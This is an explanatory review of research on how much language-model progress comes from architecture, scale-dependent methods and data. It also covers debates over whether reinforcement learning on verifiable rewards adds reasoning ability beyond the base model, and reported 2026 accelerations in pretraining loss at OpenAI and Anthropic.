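GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If AI methods had become ten times as efficient every year, the newer methods would need only about a millionth of the compute to match the older ones. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models don't look very different in design. Ho suggests that estimates may be this high because much of the gain came from better data, or because a few changes in method became more valuable as compute grew. These explanations are difficult to separate using regressions on published models, so two groups of researchers retrained models with old and new methods side by side.

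### Replacing one modern part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published language models. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10^15 FLOP, and swapped single components for older ones. For each version they tried several learning rates and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could manage. These are the gains from the newer components:

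| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Several | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) | After attention | Before attention | 1.87 |

The researchers then built a "retro" Transformer with the old schedule, activation function, word-order encoding and normalization all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They suspect that parts from the same period suit one another, so a single old part reduces efficiency more in a modern network than in a network of its own period. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several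 model sizes, while comparing individual training curves gave 2.7, so it is uncertain how much the separate gains overlap.

They also tested the LSTM, the leading design for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can use each earlier token directly. At this small scale, moving from the LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a factor of 7.9. Published estimates add factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these come to less than 100, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

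### Why a gain can grow with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. Suppose that the reducible loss is A₁ × C^(−a₁) with the old method and A₂ × C^(−a₂) with the new one. The old method with compute C′ matches the new method with compute C when

A₁ × C′^(−a₁) = A₂ × C^(−a₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

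C′/C = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute.

Take invented values of A₁ = 50 and a₁ = 0.075 for the old method, and A₂ = 100 and a₂ = 0.1 for the new one. The power of C is then one third, so every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten:

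| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.75 | 3.16 | 9.7 |
| 10^18 | 2.23 | 1.58 | 97 |
| 10^21 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 970 |

The new method is worse than the old one below about 10^12 FLOP, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models would discard it.

The table fixes the new model's compute. If 10^21 FLOP is instead the old model's budget, the new method needs 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP to match the old model's performance, a gain of 174 rather than 970. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain in this second way. Two papers could therefore report very different gains for the same two methods and the same compute figure.

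The choice of reference method matters even more for estimates of yearly progress. Suppose a company trains the new kind of model every year with 4.2 times the previous year's compute, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models. The gain in the example then rises by a factor of 4.2^(1/3), or 1.6, each year when measured against the old method, although nobody has invented anything, and doesn't rise at all when measured against last year's method. From their fitted curves, the researchers calculate that a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as compute grows, while its lead over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

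### Two changes that account for most of the gain

To find out which improvements depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, and so did Transformers trained with SGD and AdamW. The LSTM improved more slowly with scale. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times at a loss of 4.4.

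The other scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. It replaced Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which rested on a flawed sweep. The researchers calculated the gain from this switch with the loss equation instead of training models. Under the older rule, the amount of training text grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, so in very large runs the loss due to limited data falls much more slowly than it could. The two rules recommend the same model size at one level of compute, and the gain from switching grows as compute moves above or below that level.

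The first version of the paper then extrapolated both changes to the compute of notable models in 2023 and 2025:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | Gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 725 | 846 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Nearly 10 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |

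The 2023 total is within a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the 2025 total to the two scale-dependent changes. This percentage is a share of the logarithm, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The two changes together give a gain of about 8,000-fold, and everything else gives only 2.6-fold. A later version of the paper revised some measurements, raising the gain at the smallest scale from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold, so the totals are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

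Most of that total is an extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. In the invented example, if the old method's exponent were 0.080 instead of 0.075 and the gain at 10^15 FLOP stayed the same, the gain at 10^21 would be about 310 instead of 970.

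The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally carefully for every design, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. Removing one of these, dropout, which guards against memorizing a small dataset, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could relate any two tokens in a stretch of 128. The researchers concede that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. They cite mixed earlier evidence on the exponents. Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs in a study of speech models, but a part-LSTM design made little difference in a study of translation models.

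Mixture of experts might also be a scale-dependent change. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that puts the gain from mixture of experts at 7 times with 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times with 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

Forethought also estimates from the projections that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain by 2025 would have been 155 times instead of 21,400. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the Transformer. The first version of the paper gives only 20 for the same compute, which is hard to reconcile with 155. Either number would mean that methods improved far less for someone with a small, fixed amount of compute than for the companies that kept building larger models.

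### Byrnes's reading

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) draws on these experiments. He thinks improvements to the core learning method have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes also treats better data, methods for handling long texts, and code optimized for particular chips as separate categories.

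On this reading, regressions that show rapid algorithmic progress mostly measure the Transformer's growing lead over designs no longer in use. A commenter on the essay objected that the regressions include models of different ages with similar compute, so they should show no progress if the later models were no better. That is right in principle, but compute and date rarely vary separately in the published data.

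Byrnes checked the argument against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient programming and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600 and presents them only as a plausible split.

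Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of that team replied that the paper covers only techniques from 2012 to early 2023. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's Gopher matches two later model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on the HellaSwag benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, although Gopher's developers described no obvious improvement in method. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had far more books, about 2.1 terabytes compared with 0.1. The models differ in both data and training methods, so the comparison can't show which accounts for Gopher's advantage.

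### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Beren Millidge argued from experience in the field, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data had improved recent models far more than most changes in method had. No one had tested the question directly at that point. An experiment from September 2026 varied data and method separately, but only for pretraining.

The experimenters chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully documented open model, and differ in features such as their optimizers, normalization, activation functions and starting parameters. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger web crawl and much more elaborate filtering. The experimenters trained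 models using combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, always with the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens.

The experimenters compared the results using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They could not use loss for this because the choice of test text can change which dataset looks better, as Lourie and colleagues found. A shared test text favours models trained on similar text, and testing each model on text like its own training data favours datasets full of repetitive, predictable pages. They did use loss to choose the best model size for each combination and budget, because the dataset stays the same in those comparisons.

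At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for their shares, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations once each at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. An equation that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes interactions and chance, which a single run per combination can't separate. The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

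Their compute figures point to a stronger interaction between data and recipe. Changing only the dataset gives a gain of 12 times, and changing only the recipe gives 3.7 times. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44. But a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data found an improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. The new dataset therefore adds a factor of only about 4 once the new recipe is in place, and the new recipe adds about 1.25 once the new dataset is in place, so data has the larger effect in either order.

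An additive equation can fit the scores despite this overlap in compute. Scores do not have to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and an equation that fits 49 combinations well on average can still fit the newest pair badly.

The results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile contains medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, which probably help little with everyday questions in English. Models trained on it might have scored higher than the OpenWebText models on a programming test. Some of the 12-fold gain may also come from training on questions like those in OLMES, an effect Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for newer models on other tests.

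The figure for recipes has a different weakness, which is that the experimenters tuned mainly the learning rate. OLMo-2 came with recommended settings for small models, but for the older recipes they had to estimate the best learning rate from a few test runs. They checked at one budget that their choices were close to the best, but expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars.

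### What small runs leave out

A budget of 10^19 FLOP is about a millionth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from a filtered dataset. A large one may be able to learn from the useful parts of a messy dataset and ignore the rest. In experiments with plenty of compute and limited data, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that not filtering worked best, and that large models even benefited from text usually considered poor. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times.

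A small experiment can also understate what newer datasets contribute. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run with 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment didn't measure the benefit of the newer datasets' larger size. A model trained on 300 billion tokens, like Gopher, would have to go through OpenWebText about 33 times. In large runs, cleaner data may therefore matter less and larger datasets much more, but nobody has measured the net effect.

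Small runs are likely to undervalue model design, too. Some design changes chiefly make larger runs possible, and Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) rejects the common view that architecture research consists mainly of small tweaks to lower the loss. For example, better placement of normalization keeps training from breaking down in large networks. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, saves time and memory without reducing the number of operations, so a FLOP-based measure does not capture the improvement. The yearly experiment also fixed the context at 2,048 tokens, so it does not show the benefit of designs that make long contexts practical.

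A compute-equivalent gain describes a change of this kind poorly. If the old design fails whenever a run exceeds a certain size, no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one, so the gain is effectively infinite. Below that size, the same change might bring no gain. Gundlach and colleagues also note that several of the components they tested improved stability more than efficiency.

### Where the results conflict

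The two experiments seem to conflict, since most of the progress came from the Transformer in the first and from data in the second. Most of this disagreement arises because the second experiment, which compares yearly recipes, leaves out the two changes that dominate the first, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Every yearly recipe is a Transformer, and the experimenters chose the best model size for every combination, which removes the difference between the two rules.

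The 3.7-fold gain from recipes since 2019 is most comparable to the 1.33-fold gain (or 2.7-fold, by training curves) that Gundlach and colleagues found between their retro and modern Transformers. The 3.7-fold figure covers more changes, including the optimizer, and measures test scores instead of loss. Both results suggest that refinements to the Transformer brought only a modest gain in small models, which supports Byrnes's estimate of less than tenfold.

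They differ more on data. Gundlach and colleagues allowed a factor of 3 for better datasets, based on a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. That study used runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. But it also claimed a 10-fold gain for its own best dataset, which is close to the 12-fold gain in the yearly experiment. If filtering helps less as models grow, the 12-fold figure could be right at 10^19 FLOP but too high for a leading model.

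The results also differ on whether progress needs more compute. In the first study, most of the gain appears only as training runs grow. In the second, better data brought a 12-fold gain at a fixed compute budget. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is more consistent with gains from better data than with gains from scale-dependent methods.

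"Data" and "algorithms" overlap as categories, because developers train classifiers to select pages for modern datasets and use other models to write synthetic text. If a company improves its filter, the two experiments would record the gain under data, although it came from better software.

Repeating the yearly experiment with more compute would show whether data still has the largest effect. Training one model with each of the four combinations of the oldest and newest recipe and dataset, at 10^22 FLOP per run, would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, less than a tenth of Gopher's training compute. Finding good settings for each combination would take additional compute.

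## Reasoning gains: reinforcement learning or the base model

Since late 2024, much of the improvement in mathematics and programming has come from models post-trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first large examples, and DeepSeek-R1 matched it in January 2025 with weights anyone could download. Developers credited the reinforcement learning, but that training starts from a pretrained base model, and researchers still disagree about how much of the skill the base model already had.

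### The training loop

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Each training step has five parts:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
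3. A formula compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. The optimizer makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in worse ones less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts at the next problems.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

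If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training never shows the model a correct solution, so it can only reinforce solutions the model has already written. This is the main reason to suspect that the training adds little to the base model.

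### More reliable answers, fewer solvable problems

To test that suspicion, researchers compare models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

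pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
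|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training greatly improved the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems than the trained one. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 given many attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a set of 51 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed.

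Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. The researchers read its answers to the hardest AIME questions it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Distillation, in contrast, widened the range. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

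The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence that few new solutions appeared. When the researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO after 150 steps, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. A clear loss appeared only when they kept training with GRPO. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found no consistent loss in other trained models, but it tested only up to 10 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' study, the base models usually overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts.

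Pass@256 also matters only to users who can check answers. Someone who can't check them gains nothing from one correct attempt among 255 wrong ones, so the improvement that matters to them is the rise in pass@1. But a program that can test many candidate solutions is worse off if pass@256 falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search help most on the problems most at risk, which are those the base model solves only occasionally.

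### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out existing skills, a poor reward might do it too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics. They kept the training problems and settings the same and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The model scored 49.4% before training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gained this much:

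| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. Two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse with random and wrong rewards, although OLMo 2 improved clearly with correct ones.

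An unusual behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B helps explain the difference. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and, with no way to run it, made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Within 15 training steps, every kind of reward except the random one raised the share of answers with code to around 90%. Random rewards raised it more slowly, but eventually to 95.6%. To test whether the code caused the gain, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose to 64.4%, an increase about half as large as the one from training with correct rewards. The same sentence cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

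Random rewards can change a model's behavior because of clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Without clipping, they should have no average effect, because they push each token's probability up as often as down. Once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20% of its starting value, clipping blocks further movement in that direction. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token that starts at 50% can reach a limit on either side, at 40% or 60%, but one that starts at 85% can reach only the lower limit, 68%, because the upper one would be 102%. Clipping therefore stops some decreases in the probability of likely tokens but never stops an increase, so habits that were already common become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably helped, and the result varied with the random seed.

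With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code later fell while accuracy without code rose, so these rewards did more than strengthen the habit of using code. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than all the models. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues conclude in their 2026 revision that the gains from random rewards are not genuine improvements in capability.

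Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tested two of these methods on other model families. One rewards the majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, brought no gain elsewhere. Random rewards can serve as a control in such tests. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, so a new reward has to produce a larger gain on that model to show that it helps.

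### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler reason for Qwen's response to random rewards, that it had seen the test questions during pretraining. Researchers call this contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
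| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, although it hadn't seen all the information needed to solve them. It completed none of the newest questions, so a general ability to guess how questions end can't explain the result.

The researchers then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps each and tested it on 300 others, then repeated this with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical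 strength, explains the gains from random rewards.

Contamination on MATH-500 is hard to dispute, but this experiment doesn't show that it caused the whole gain. Long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being new, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of the usual 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in well-known questions, which it could not do by recalling answers. When they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped using code. Qwen may therefore have memorized ways of solving familiar types of question as well as particular answers.

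Researchers still disagree about this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and supports the memorization account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination, and notes that its training datasets are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. However, a list of sources is weak evidence against contamination, because copies of a dataset can reach a model through ordinary web pages.

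### The score before training

The measured gain also depends on the starting score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.3% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, 15 points more than Shao and colleagues measured for the same model. Prompts probably account for much of the difference. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which the base model had not been trained on, lowered its score substantially, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to the format. Training with correct rewards raised the score in Shao and colleagues' experiment to 78.5%, a gain of about 29 points. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be about 14 points.

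*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retested many published models with the same software, suitable prompts and repeated runs. It found that even the choice of computer cluster could change a score on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
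| The same, after reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning (Open-RS1) | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped base models on MATH-500, but Oat-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to the newer AIME questions. The distilled model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and most attempts to improve it further did not help significantly. DeepScaleR was the exception and improved on both years' questions.

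Supervised training on solutions from a stronger model held up better on new questions. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 7.3% for the model it started from. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can give a model solutions it did not already have.

### Longer training and its ceiling

One objection to all these experiments is that they used too little training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained directly from the base model, but that this was only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also describes ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies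 beyond those of its base model. But ProRL also used several techniques to keep training stable and attempts varied. Longer training alone may not explain its result, since longer training reduced pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

Khatri and colleagues carried out a much larger scaling sweep, mostly at Meta, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted this curve to each run:

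R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value for their best recipe, three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and nine times gives 99%.

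In the researchers' longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Different training recipes had different performance ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. But when the researchers removed this change from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed. The precision fix interacts with the other improvements, so its measured effect is much smaller when it is removed from the finished recipe than when it is added to the original one.

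The starting model also affects the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models differ in more than size, so this is stronger evidence for an effect of the starting model than for an effect of parameter count. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to average success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Average success rises both when a model becomes more reliable and when it finds new solutions, so a higher ceiling doesn't show which of these happened.

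### Problems the base model never solves

A more direct test uses a task that the base model fails on every attempt, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) mixed easier versions of a path-finding task into the training data, and the model learned to solve a harder version it had never solved before. It could practise skills on the easier versions, such as following a branch to its end and going back, and use them on the harder one.

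*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make a model able to solve problems that were out of reach in practice, just by improving its accuracy on steps it already knows. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently. The whole solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so pass@256 is only 0.4%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95% without teaching any new kind of step, a single attempt succeeds 7.7% of the time and pass@256 is almost 100%.

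The harder case is a solution that combines skills in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution followed one pattern or a longer pattern built on it. The base model very rarely applied these patterns to the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts as the training budget. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use these patterns through reinforcement learning on the other puzzles.

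*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. It trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if that training had covered only separate problems. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model first learned separate functions and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Separate skills do seem to be necessary, though. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found, on both a Llama model and Qwen, that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only after the model had learned the parts.

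Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why such gains may not show up in pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's attempts more alike and cause it to stop solving other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model started to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

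When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so the training presumably worked partly by making failed approaches less likely. This result is evidence against Yue and colleagues' broader claim, although it comes from the model family most often affected by contamination. Memorization is unlikely to explain the gain on Minerva, one of the benchmarks, because Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete only 0.4% of Minerva questions when they were truncated.

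By late 2026, the dispute had largely shifted from whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to when it does. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning, how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately. If the model already finds complete solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make them more frequent. If it can perform the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided that some attempts succeed. If it cannot perform the steps, it probably needs other training first.

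Qu tested this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some models that performed every step reliably failed to improve with reinforcement learning because none of their attempts contained a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to produce occasional successes, after which reinforcement learning brought large gains. Because the worked examples and reinforcement learning interact, the final ability can't be attributed to either alone. It is harder to check whether the same conditions apply to the largest models, because the companies behind the leading closed models don't release the base models that outsiders would need to test.

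## The 2026 acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI published data showing that its base models' pretraining loss had fallen much faster in 2026 than in the previous three years, but it did not release the models. Anthropic published its own loss curve 12 days later. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had just finished studying why Anthropic's models were improving faster. Outsiders have proposed several causes for these accelerations, but they can't run ablations on either company's models. They rely instead on dates, slopes and comparisons between finished models.

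### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI methods use the intelligence of a model trained to predict a very large body of text, and that better prediction is therefore the key to understanding progress in AI. For this reason, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

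OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5 on its internal code to avoid contamination, since it can keep that code out of the training data.

The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token:

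| Model or level | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

### A break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, present METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, which fits the loss with two straight lines. If the lines meet at the break, the fit has this form:

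loss = a − b × t − d × max(0, t − t*)

Here t is the date in years and t* is the date of the break. Loss falls by b per year before the break and by b + d per year after it. A program sets all four constants to bring the line as close as possible to the points. METR's fit put the break in February 2026. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted.

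The ratio between the slopes depends heavily on the earlier, slower one. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of about 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's own range as about 4 to 10, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI has also kept up the faster rate for only about nine months so far.

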